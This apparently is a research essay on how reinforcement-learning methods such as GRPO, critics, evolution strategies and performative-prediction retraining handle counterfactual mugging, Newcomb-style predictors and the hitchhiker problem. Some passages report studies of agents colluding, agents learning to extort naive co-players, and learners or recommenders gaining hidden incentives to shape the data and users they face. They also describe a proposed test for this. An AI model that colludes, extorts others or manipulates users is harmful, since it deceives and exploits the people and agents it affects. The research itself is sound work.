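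A baseline that averages over all episodes from the start has a milder effect. In the original hitchhiker problem it equals 9p, so the credit for each payment and the slope are both 9(1 − p), which still favours paying. In counterfactual mugging with a recorded query, baselines leave the slope at +4.5 because the agent's draw doesn't influence whether anyone asks it.

### Comparing answers within a group

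Language models are often trained with the average reward for a prompt as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the result as its credit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this credit reflects only how an answer compares with others to the same prompt.

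The subtraction removes any reward that all the answers share. If the prompt describes the agent's arrival in the city, every answer comes after the rescue, so they all receive the 10 and it cancels.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the stakes. Suppose a share p of the answers in a large group pay, and paying changes the reward by d. The standard deviation is then |d|√(p(1 − p)), and dividing d by it leaves a slope of 1/√(p(1 − p)) in the direction of the better answer. At p = 0.5, the slope is 2 whether the stake is 1 or 1,000,000.

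When an agent acts over many steps, its group can consist of whole episodes. According to *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO is a common foundation for training such agents, and it credits every token in an episode with the episode's outcome. Casper's whole-return rule is therefore in regular use, though with a baseline. If each hitchhiker episode starts in the desert, a same-sample driver produces returns of 9 and 0. Payers score above the group's average, so the agent learns to pay. With a fresh-sample driver, it still learns to refuse. The fresh-sample case seems more likely in practice, since an outsider who can predict a language model will rarely know the random numbers that select its tokens.

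Finer-grained credit assignment weakens the case for paying. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep the comparison between whole episodes and add one between actions taken in the same state, based on discounted reward-to-go. They report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and more than 9% on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, so developers have good reason to adopt the method.

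In the hitchhiker problem with a perfect same-sample driver, every agent in the city has a reward-to-go of −1. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a group with identical returns gives no learning signal. Only the comparison of whole episodes therefore has any effect here. Once the driver makes mistakes, a few refusers reach the city and get 0 where payers get −1. The comparison within the city then favours refusing and works against the comparison of whole episodes. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect. With 1% errors and p = 0.5, the standard deviation in the city is about 0.1, so the slope of −0.02 becomes −0.2. Feng and colleagues warn more generally that groups with little variation get disproportionately large updates.

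### When real and simulated requests share a group

If the queries are recorded, an ordinary policy gradient has its full slope of +4.5 in counterfactual mugging. With group-relative training, the result depends on which calls the algorithm compares, for example when p = 0.5, groups are large, and there are as many simulated requests as real ones.

If the two kinds of request form separate groups, each group has its own average and standard deviation, so the 10 no longer outweighs the 1. Paying is better among the simulated requests, with a slope of +2, and worse among the real ones, with a slope of −2. Each kind occurs in half of the episodes, so the average slope is zero. If real requests were slightly more common, the agent would learn to refuse.

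If the branches share a group, a quarter of the answers return 10, a quarter return −1 and half return 0. The average is 2.25 and the standard deviation is about 4.5. Paying returns 4.5 on average and refusing returns 0, so the slope is about 4.5/4.5 = 1, and the agent learns to pay.

Either arrangement could arise unintentionally. The implementation in *PGPO* (2026) groups two steps if the text of their observations matches exactly and their episodes belong to the same batch of attempts at a task. A simulated request would therefore be grouped with an identically worded real one in the same batch. But Feng and colleagues start all the episodes in a batch from identical conditions. If those conditions include the result of the coin flip, each batch contains only heads or only tails, so real and simulated requests are never grouped together.

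Developers can also keep the groups separate while preserving the difference in stakes between them. Feng and colleagues consider skipping the division, which restores the slope of +4.5. Another option is to subtract each group's own average but scale all groups together, as *ActionOPD* (2026) does to preserve the relative size of the credits in different groups. The 10 would then again count ten times as much as the 1.

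### Bootstrapped value estimates

Many methods replace part of the observed return with an estimate from a critic, a learned function that estimates the reward still to come after each observation. Bootstrapping trains the critic on its own later estimates. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate for the current observation toward the sum of the next reward and its estimate for the next observation. The action gets credit for the amount by which that sum exceeds the current estimate.

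Once the critic is accurate, this is equivalent to using reward-to-go with a baseline for the observation. Against a fresh-sample driver, the critic's estimate for the city is −p, so paying gets a credit of −1 + p and refusing gets p. The difference is −1, and the slope is −q, as in the table. Against a perfect same-sample driver, the estimate is −1, so paying gets a credit of 0. The reward of 10 doesn't enter either calculation, because the agent received it before reaching the city.

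Bootstrapping carries information backward along an episode but not from one branch to another. In counterfactual mugging, the critic's estimate for the moment before the coin flip is 5q − 0.5p, which includes rewards from both branches, but training uses it only to credit actions taken before the flip. If, before the flip, the agent could sign a binding contract to pay, and the predictor knew of the contract, the agent would learn to sign, because signing is worth 4.5. Without a contract, it would still learn to refuse to pay after tails.

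Recorded queries can bring the second branch into the critic's estimates, though bootstrapping may then distort them. Suppose the hitchhiker always pays, and the critic receives the same observation for the driver's query and the request in the city. The reward still to come is 9 at the query and −1 in the city, so the correct average is 4. But after the query, the critic adds the 10 for the rescue to its estimate V for the next observation, which is identical to the query. The estimate therefore settles at V = ½(10 + V) + ½(−1), or V = 9. The learner still prefers paying in this example, but the critic has counted part of the value of being rescued as future reward for an agent that is already in the city.

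Bell and colleagues mention that an agent could instead learn an estimate of expected return that takes the policy itself as an input. In counterfactual mugging, the agent could learn J(p,p) from the returns of different policies, and the estimate's slope would be +4.5 without any record of the predictor's queries. They think this could in principle avoid the failures of ordinary value estimates, but it is not yet clear how practical it would be.

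## Whether the agent goes on learning after it has observed

An agent that has learned to pay in counterfactual mugging can unlearn this if it keeps learning after it sees the coin land tails, because from then on refusing always earns more reward than paying.

In the original problem, the agent chooses only once after tails, so it has little opportunity to learn. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a post by Abram Demski, describes a version in which the predictor comes back every week, forever, and asks for money again because of the same coin flip. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have received the larger sum in every week in which its simulated self paid. Before the flip, each week of paying has an expected value of 4.5 in the payoffs used so far, so the ex ante optimal policy is to keep paying forever. But after a hundred weeks in the tails branch, the agent has seen only losses,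 and Demski suspects that many readers would begin to doubt the policy.

The agent can change its behaviour in three ways during those weeks. Training may continue to adjust its weights. The weights may stay fixed while the agent adapts to results held in its memory or its context (the text a language model can currently read). Or the agent may learn nothing from reward but plan each choice using its knowledge that the coin landed tails.

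### Changes to the weights

Suppose training mixes whole-game updates with branch-only updates. A whole-game update scores the policy over heads and tails together and has the full slope of +4.5. A branch-only update uses only what happens after tails, where paying costs 1, so its slope is −1. If a share w of equally sized updates is branch-only, the average slope is

4.5(1 − w) − w = 4.5 − 5.5w.

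This slope is positive as long as w, the branch-only share of updates, is below 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, because one whole-game update offsets four and a half branch-only ones. With an even mix the slope is +1.75 and the agent keeps paying, but at 90% branch-only it is −0.45 and the agent learns to refuse.

The 82% figure assumes that the whole-game updates account for the policy's effect on the prediction. An ordinary policy gradient that does not record the predictor's query has a slope of −0.5 even over the whole game, so the agent would not keep paying under any mix of whole-game and branch-only updates. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, also lowers the threshold. At p = 0.5, the branch-only slope is then −2, and the whole-game slope is about +1 if real and simulated requests share a group. The agent then keeps paying only if less than a third of its updates are branch-only.

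If whole-game training ends and the agent keeps learning after tails, every new update is branch-only. How long the agent keeps paying then depends on its probability of paying, p, when whole-game training ended. Suppose p is a logistic function of a single parameter and the step size is 0.1. Under the average policy gradient, p takes about 1,100 updates to fall from 0.99 to 0.5, and about 10,100 to fall from 0.999 to 0.5. Learning from group comparisons is similarly delayed, because a group in which every answer is to pay provides no learning signal. At p = 0.999, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers contain a refusal.

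Experiments without predictors suggest that an agent eventually loses its old behaviour. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that all three learners it compared ended close to the full score after the reward changed sign while learning continued. Stored experience can slow the change. In a simple catching game with reversed actions, the value-learning method DQN adapted less well than a newer method, Disco, when DQN kept its buffer of old experience, but better than Disco when the researchers cleared the buffer at the switch. A buffer that still held whole-game episodes might likewise keep the agent paying for longer, provided that training on those episodes had the full slope.

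Developers can also limit the drift directly. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) continue a game-playing network's policy-gradient training from its current position in a game and penalize it for moving away from the policy it started with. They prove that this penalty bounds the change in strategy even when the extra training runs to convergence, as long as that reference policy stays fixed.

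In the tails branch, training with a penalty of strength η on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) multiplies the odds of paying by e^(−1/η). An agent that starts at p = 0.99 settles at about 0.97 if η = 1, at 0.64 if η = 0.25, and below 0.01 if η = 0.1. The penalty therefore preserves paying only if η is large compared with the 1 at stake. It would preserve a bad habit just as well. Developers also have reasons to want further learning. In Battleship, players with the extra training won more than 80% of games against opponents without it.

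### Where the episode starts

If a new training episode starts at the observation, every update uses only the returns from the observed branch. Even an evolution strategy, which scores whole policies, would then lower p. Comparing p = 0.6 with p = 0.4, it would measure returns of −0.6 and −0.4, which give a slope of −1.

The hitchhiker problem changes in the same way. With a same-sample driver and whole-return credit, an episode that starts in the desert has a slope of +9. If the episode instead starts in the city and the agent draws a new action, the rescue falls outside the episode and the slope is −1. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by starting episodes from saved points partway through a task.

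The damage comes from losing the other branch. If developers also ran episodes that began just after heads, in proportion to the coin's odds, an evolution strategy that averaged over all the episodes would recover 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = +4.5.

### Adapting in context with the weights fixed

A language-model agent can improve over repeated attempts because its context holds earlier attempts and their rewards. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and it can override what training favoured. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which models improved on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) even though the best options were the opposite of those in training.

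No published experiment seems to have tested whether a policy trained to pay a predictor keeps paying when rewards within an episode favor refusing. The nearest evidence concerns other trained dispositions. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to call a coding tool, with a bonus for each use. They then fixed the weights and gave it easy problems on which using the tool was mostly wasteful, keeping the results in its context. Its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% before the easy problems to 17.2% after five rounds of them. Without the GRPO training, the model's use fell only from 45.2% to 24.8%, so the trained model ended up using the tool less than the untrained one.

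In a second experiment, eight agents decided whether to collude. When four colluders were enough to succeed, GRPO training cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate climbed again as the agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding.

These results suggest that an agent might soon stop paying after tails, but it isn't clear that the rewards caused the change. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, replaced the true rewards in models' contexts with flipped or random ones. Of 360 pairs of a coding task and a model, 147 improved when the context held earlier attempts with their true rewards. True rewards did better than both flipped and random ones in only 14 of these 147 pairs. Showing a model some earlier answers without rewards raised the share of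 its new answers that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%.

Han and colleagues' model may therefore have stopped using the tool partly because its context was full of solutions that didn't use it. For the same reason, an agent whose context is full of its own payments might keep paying despite the losses recorded beside them. But Kwon and colleagues tested general-purpose models, and developers can train a model specifically to learn from reward in context.

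### An outer loop that scores whole episodes

Such training has two levels. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), a slow outer algorithm adjusts the weights of a recurrent network, and the network's changing activations act as a fast inner learner. The network keeps its activations throughout a trial, a series of attempts at one task, and the outer algorithm maximizes the reward of the whole trial. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with language models, whose context takes the place of the activations. Its outer reward counts the successes over three attempts at each task.

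If all the weeks that follow one coin flip in the weekly mugging count as a single episode, an agent that pays for k weeks and then stops gets −k after tails and 10k after heads, an average of 4.5k. Over ten weeks, an inner learner that stops after three payments averages 13.5, and one that pays every week averages 45. An outer loop that maximizes this average therefore selects an inner learner that ignores its losses after tails.

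This requires the training episodes to include both results of the coin toss, and the outer score to count the rewards from both. The outer algorithm must also capture the prediction effect. Lin and colleagues use GRPO, which would not capture it unless training recorded the predictor's queries.

*Non-myopia stories* argues that gradient descent within an episode reinforces only behavior that raises reward in that episode, but that an outer loop can select for behavior that raises reward over many episodes, for example by replacing the worst agents in a population with copies of the best. It cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding an outer loop sometimes had this effect.

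*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that an outer reward can teach a model when to disregard a bad result. Its experiments used small language models trained from scratch on a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes a hidden change makes the key useless and another tool works instead. For chests that change 5% of the time, switching tools is justified after two failures but not after one. Reinforcement learning on the outcome of whole games lowered the models' probability of switching after one failure from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two from 56% to 77%.

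The comparison with counterfactual mugging is only partial, because a single failure of the key is weak evidence about what will work next. In counterfactual mugging, each loss after tails is an accurate guide to the next one, and the agent would have to pay despite that evidence. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that training could not reinforce a choice that almost never occurred. When the models' original training data showed the correct switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it with the standard amount of training, though 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much. Similarly, an outer loop could select for paying through a run of losses only if some agents already did so.

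Ordinary tasks, by contrast, reward an agent for continuing to learn from what it observes. Lin and colleagues train on games such as Minesweeper and Wordle, where an agent does better by acting on what earlier attempts revealed. Their 14-billion-parameter model carried this habit over to unfamiliar tasks, matching GPT-5.2 on two games it had not seen in training. A model with this habit might well apply it after tails too, unless its training had included cases in which following the recent rewards lowers the total score.

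Other agents can exploit the habit. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against many different opponents, so that the agents learned to adapt within an episode. They then froze the weights of one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by getting it to adapt toward cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters trained against each other, both became more cooperative. The players reacted to each other's past moves and had no access to each other's policies, so cooperation had ordinary future benefits that paying after tails lacks.

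### Planning from updated beliefs

An agent that plans at the moment of choice can refuse even if its trained policy would pay. It takes as given that the coin fell tails, so it compares −1 for paying with 0 for refusing. Poker programs have a related problem when they refine a precomputed strategy during play.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a small game. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player can sell the coin, which is worth $0.50 after heads and −$0.50 after tails, or let the second player guess how it landed. A correct guess costs the first player $1, and a wrong one earns the first player $1. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time, which holds the first player to an average of zero. If the two sale values are swapped, the second player should guess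 heads 75% of the time. The second player's best strategy therefore depends on the sale values, even though the coin can no longer be sold by the time the second player guesses.

Now suppose the second player plans from updated beliefs. In the strategy computed in advance, the first player offers the guess three quarters of the time after heads and half the time after tails. Heads is therefore 60% likely when an offer is made, so the second player always guesses heads. A first player who anticipates this can sell after heads, offer the guess after tails, and average $0.75. Brown and Sandholm call such planning "unsafe". In safe versions, the planning problem gives the opponent the option of taking the value available against the original strategy instead of entering the branch. This guarantees that the new plan is no easier to exploit than the old one.

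Safe planning of this kind probably wouldn't make an agent pay after tails. In the guessing game, the second player goes wrong by trusting a fixed belief about the opponent. Against an opponent who plays optimally, both guesses are equally good once the offer has come, so the second player loses nothing by mixing them in the right proportions. But paying after tails costs the agent 1, however accurate its beliefs are.

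The infra-Bayesian update that Aryal and colleagues implement could change the choice, because it keeps the value of ruled-out branches. Suppose a policy in counterfactual mugging pays with probability p. After tails, the update would keep the original weight of 0.5 on tails and add an offset of 0.5 × 10p = 5p for heads. The policy's value is then 5p − 0.5p = 4.5p, which is highest when p = 1, so the agent pays.

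This works only if the agent calculates the offset separately for each policy, since a fixed offset adds the same amount to paying and refusing. The update ends with a rescaling, which reduces the rule to ordinary Bayesian updating when there is only one hypothesis. If the agent rescaled each policy's value separately, the 5p would disappear and the agent would refuse.

### A request that comes only once

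Chris Leong asked on GreaterWrong why an agent should pay if it meets the request only once and never committed to paying beforehand. The simple argument for refusing is that the agent would give up money and gain nothing. Leong considers it circular to reply that paying does better on average, because the average includes a world the agent knows it is not in, and the dispute is over whether such worlds should count.

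Demski answered that if the case really is one-off and the agent has learned nothing before it, refusing is no more reasonable than paying, and any behaviour is reasonable, because the agent has had no chance to learn how to choose. But evolution or a designer shaped real agents, and Demski counts that earlier work as a kind of thinking ahead. The case for paying must therefore come from what the agent learned earlier, perhaps in similar problems, when both results of the coin flip were still possible. Demski accepts that a learner may refuse a finite number of times before it learns better, but not that it should refuse forever.

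Leong objected that an agent can learn about the set-up from reliable reports without experiencing repeated cases, and that treating decision theory as advice for future choices assumes the conclusion. Leong also favours updateless reasoning in the end, so the disagreement is about its justification.

Demski's argument seems right as a description of trained agents. A single request doesn't determine what a network will do, because that depends on which branches its training covered and how it generalizes from them. But the argument doesn't settle how much the agent should go on learning. In the later post, Demski points out that an agent needs a broad range of initial hypotheses to learn, and that a fully updateless agent may keep making sacrifices for absurd hypotheses. For example, if it initially gave a 50% chance to living among lizards who richly reward agents for refusing counterfactual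 muggings, it might refuse such muggings on Earth forever.

Demski therefore considers agents that eventually take every fact into account. Such an agent would stop paying if the predictor reused one coin forever, but Demski wants it to learn to pay when each request comes with a fresh coin. The slopes fit this distinction. Some fresh coins still land heads, so training that credits the predictor's queries keeps its slope of +4.5. With one coin that has landed tails, every later update is branch-only, so branch-only updates eventually exceed 82% of the total. Demski leaves open whether an updateless agent can start with hypotheses broad enough for learning and still behave this way.

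## Whether the predictor reads the current policy or an earlier one

An evolution strategy finds the full slope of +4.5 in counterfactual mugging because the predictor reads each altered version of the policy before that version earns its return. Many predictors would instead be lagged, meaning that they work from an earlier version of the policy. For example, someone might predict an AI agent from last month's transcripts or an old copy of its weights. The agent's current policy then can't influence the prediction it faces now, only those in later episodes, and by then training may have changed the policy.

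### A lag of k episodes

Suppose that in opaque Newcomb the predictor reads the policy from k episodes ago. With pₙ as the probability of one-boxing in episode n, the expected return of that episode is

10pₙ₋ₖ + 5(1 − pₙ).

Raising the probability p of one-boxing in episode n lowers expected reward in that episode by 5 per unit of p and raises it in episode n + k by 10 per unit. A method that scores one episode at a time counts only the loss, even if it scores whole policies. Suppose an evolution strategy tries p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 for one episode each. The predictor fills the boxes after reading earlier versions of the policy, so the contents don't depend on which of these two versions is running. The version with p = 0.4 earns 1 more on average, which gives a slope of −5. If the predictor read the two versions being tried, the slope would be +5.

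The learner can drift all the way to two-boxing even if the predictor is almost perfectly accurate. For example, if the learner's probability of one-boxing, p, falls by 0.001 per episode and the predictor reads the policy from ten episodes earlier, the prediction is never off by more than 0.01.

Training can capture the effect of choices on predictions if it credits those choices with rewards from later episodes. If it discounts those rewards by a factor g per episode, it favors one-boxing only when 10gᵏ is more than 5, where k is the lag in episodes. At g = 0.9, the discounted benefit is 5.3 for a lag of six episodes and 4.8 for seven, so the lag can be at most six. At g = 0.99, it can be as long as 68. Ordinary training on separate episodes corresponds to g = 0, so even a lag of one episode is too long.

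Developers can also run each candidate policy for W episodes in a row and compare the totals. For the first k episodes, the predictor still reads the previous policy. A one-boxer therefore gives up 5 in each of the W episodes but gains 10 in only W − k of them. It beats a two-boxer if 10(W − k) is more than 5W, so W has to exceed 2k. With a lag of six episodes, each candidate has to run for at least 13. The next candidate receives the full boxes that a one-boxer earns in its last k episodes.

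The tolerable lag depends on the stakes. In counterfactual mugging, the later benefit of paying is ten times its cost, so at g = 0.9 the lag can be up to 21 episodes, and W need only exceed about 1.1k. In XOR blackmail, training favours refusing with or without a lag. A sender who knows only an old policy can't foresee the owner's draw, so paying is no longer evidence about termites. Paying costs 1,000 now and brings more letters later.

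Some predictors would respond gradually instead of after a fixed delay. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models a population whose response depends on both the newest classifier and the population's current state, for example because some groups learn about a new classifier sooner than others. In a simple version for Newcomb's problem, the predictor moves its estimate a fraction a of the way toward the agent's current policy after each episode. The discounted benefit of one-boxing is then 10ag/(1 − g(1 − a)). At g = 0.9 this exceeds 5 only if a is above 1/9, so one-boxing is not worthwhile if the predictor closes less than about 11% of the gap per episode.

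### Stable and optimal policies

Brown and colleagues were extending a framework that covers any model whose deployment changes the data it meets. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and thereby makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point Z. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected loss on the data it brings about itself:

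θ_PO = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss on the data that the stable model brings about:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

In the second formula, the data stay fixed while θ varies. For an agent facing a predictor, the performatively optimal policy p maximizes J(p,p), so it is the ex ante optimal policy. A stable policy p\* maximizes J(p,p\*) over p. For a single decision, a policy is stable if and only if it is ratifiable.

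Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction shifts the true probability by εθX. Under squared loss, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% when X is +1, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts about 83%, but the coin lands heads only about 77% of the time. This overestimate makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected loss from 0.1875 to about 0.183.

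Each round of repeated retraining finds the best model for the data that the last deployed model produced, then deploys the new model. For an agent, this means maximizing J(p,q) with q set to the previous policy, so the response to that policy stays fixed during each round. In the coin example, starting from θ = 0, the successive values are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, which approach the stable point at 0.25. In opaque Newcomb, the first round produces a two-boxer, and later rounds change nothing.

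Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. They also prove that under similar conditions the stable points lie close to the optimum. This second result does not apply to Newcomb's problem, where the return is linear in p and the stable and optimal policies are at opposite ends of the range of p. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

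In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson connect the two concepts to decision theory. They consider an oracle, an AI system that is scored on the accuracy of its predictions but can influence the outcome by announcing them. If the oracle chooses causally and believes its influence on the world is only acausal, it can ratify only stable predictions. They match performative optimality with evidential choice. Evidential and updateless choice agree here because the oracle has no prior observation to condition on and its action is the prediction itself.

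Treutlein and Hudson add that the kind of prediction the oracle learns depends on the training method. Gradient steps that hold the outcome distribution fixed lead to stable predictions, whereas policy gradients on the oracle's sampled predictions lead toward optimal ones. Policy gradients do so because the world responds to each sampled prediction before that prediction is scored. If the response affected only the next episode's score, policy gradients would not lead toward optimal predictions either.

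Mixing several policies doesn't preserve one-boxing. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Farina and Perdomo use no-regret algorithms in a setting where the data may depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models, including with any lag. Regret is how much better the best fixed choice would have done than the learner, given how the environment actually responded, and a no-regret algorithm drives its average regret to zero. In opaque Newcomb, always two-boxing would have earned 5 more in every episode in which the learner one-boxed, whatever the lag. The share of episodes in which a no-regret learner one-boxes must therefore go to zero.

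Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extends this idea to agents that act over many steps. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no rival policy would have done better in the environments that the mixture produced. The rival "does not receive its own performative effect", so if the mixture two-boxes, a one-boxing rival would still find the boxes empty. Mandal also defines a weaker, local stability that weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it. Local stability can be reached in any environment, but Mandal constructs one in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

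Giving the environment time to adjust to the policy is not enough either. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank et al., 2024) considers environments that depend on their own previous state as well as on the deployed policy. Its retraining method can deploy the same policy several times before updating it, so that the environment can adjust. The method reaches an approximately stable policy, since each update still optimizes against a fixed environment. In Newcomb's problem, such an update would favour two-boxing no matter how long the predictor had to adjust.

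To reach the optimum, training has to compare the returns that policies earn after the environment has responded to each one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* does this by measuring the value of slightly altered policies, each in the environment that results from deploying it, and estimating a gradient from the differences, much as an evolution strategy does. The method reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time if a regularizing term in the objective outweighs the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The proof assumes that the environment responds immediately. With a lag of k episodes, developers would have to deploy each altered policy for more than k episodes before measuring its value.

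### A learner that plays against its past self

An experiment from 2020 comes close to Newcomb's problem with a lag of one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had a learner play a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent's move was the learner's own move from the previous step. The learner didn't observe that move. It received these rewards:

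| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | +½ | 0 |

The expected reward is J(p,q) = q − 0.5p − 0.5, where p is the probability that the agent cooperates now and q is the probability that it cooperated on the previous step. Apart from a constant and a factor of ten, this is the return in opaque Newcomb. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the reward on the next step by 1.

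Krueger and colleagues wanted the learner to be myopic, that is, to care only about its present reward and so defect. They were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can improve their accuracy by making users easier to predict. A learner that mostly cooperated failed their test. The basic learner, which used a simple policy-gradient method called REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, almost never failed.

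Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, changed the result. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Although each learner still trained only on its present reward, learners in large populations often ended up cooperating when T was small.

One reason is that population-based training can select over a longer time than the learners do. It ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval, when one that had cooperated throughout was earning 0 and one that had defected throughout was earning −½. In a control experiment, an outer REINFORCE loop maximized the total reward over the last T steps, and cooperation appeared only when T was more than 1. The earlier calculation for W agrees in direction, since with a lag of one step,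 cooperating raises the total if the window is longer than two steps.

Population-based training also produced cooperation at T = 1, where a longer horizon can't be the explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection instead favors cooperators because of a correlation between steps. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperators tend to get their payoffs from the better row of the table. In their example, one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting and earns +½, so the algorithm copies it over another learner. But the advantage of defecting lasts only one step in each environment. On the next step, the original defector earns −½ because of its earlier defection, while the cooperators earn 0.

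A further experiment tested the second explanation by running Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. The learner explored 10% of the time and averaged all its past rewards for each action. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, and the cooperation persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Whenever the learner switched to defecting, its earlier defections soon reduced its rewards, so the average reward for defecting fell and it switched back. The ε-greedy learner that mostly one-boxes succeeds because of the same kind of mixing.

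To get this result, the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of being punished for defecting and set the opponent's first move to cooperation. Without such a start, the learner always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a learner that gets no credit for future rewards can settle into cooperation, but it gives little reason to expect this from an arbitrary starting point.

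Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the next learner in a copy gets the benefit of the previous one's cooperation. This reduced cooperation in the population-based runs to nearly the level of the basic learner, though with ten learners and T = 1 it still occurred up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning runs were mostly cooperative. Rotation would work the same way against a lagged predictor if the predictor belonged to a copy of the environment and read that copy's previous learner. If the predictor read the learner that was about to choose, rotation would make no difference.

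In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers think context swapping is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment grow different over time, so the best recommendations in one copy may be poor ones in another.

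A later post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, proposes testing language models on the same game, either by describing the goal in a prompt or by fine-tuning the model with myopic reinforcement learning in the game. It describes the second version as more informative and treats cooperation in that version as a strong warning sign. A commenter objected that a model might cooperate only because it was imitating an agent that plans ahead. The post reports no results, and nobody seems to have published a test of language models on this game since.

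The proposal starts from the idea that pretraining on text gives a language model no incentive to influence the future, because its outputs don't affect its training data. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes this argument and adds that the assumption no longer holds once models train on AI-written text. A model's outputs may then affect its successors' training data, one model generation later. But training that scores each model only on its own data still doesn't reward it for its effect on successors.

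### Credit across the episodes in which others learn

Researchers who study multiple learning agents have deliberately extended the credit for an action beyond the episode in which it is taken. Their agents face opponents that update their policies between episodes, so an action's most important effect may come after the episode has ended. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) calls these opponents naive learners because they treat all other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

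In their set-up, a learning-aware agent plays a naive learner in B parallel games. After each episode the naive learner updates its policy on all B games, and a series of such episodes forms one meta-episode. The learning-aware agent keeps the history of the whole meta-episode in view and updates only at the end. Its method, COALA-PG, credits each action with

(1/B) × (reward still to come in this game and episode) + (1/B) × (reward in all B games in later episodes).

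The second part covers all the games because the opponent learns from all of them together. A single action shifts the opponent's update by only about 1/B, but the updated opponent then plays in every game. Without this correction, the current episode's reward counts too much and the learner loses the signal from its influence on the opponent.

The first test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player −1. COALA-PG agents learned to extort naive learners by shaping them into cooperating early in the meta-episode and exploiting them toward the end. When trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, they extorted the naive ones and cooperated with each other. An earlier method, M-FOS, which gives too much weight to the present episode, led the whole group to defect.

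Cooperation also failed when every agent in the group was learning-aware. In such a group, no agent can watch another learn between episodes, so the gradients contain no information about how defecting now will change an opponent later. Assigning credit over a longer span therefore helped only when some opponents responded within that span.

The second game, CleanUp-lite, has two players who earn reward by picking apples. Apples grow faster when the players clean a nearby river, but each prefers that the other do it, and either can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. COALA-PG agents got naive opponents to clean more and zap less. When they played each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly and earned more than agents trained by the baseline methods.

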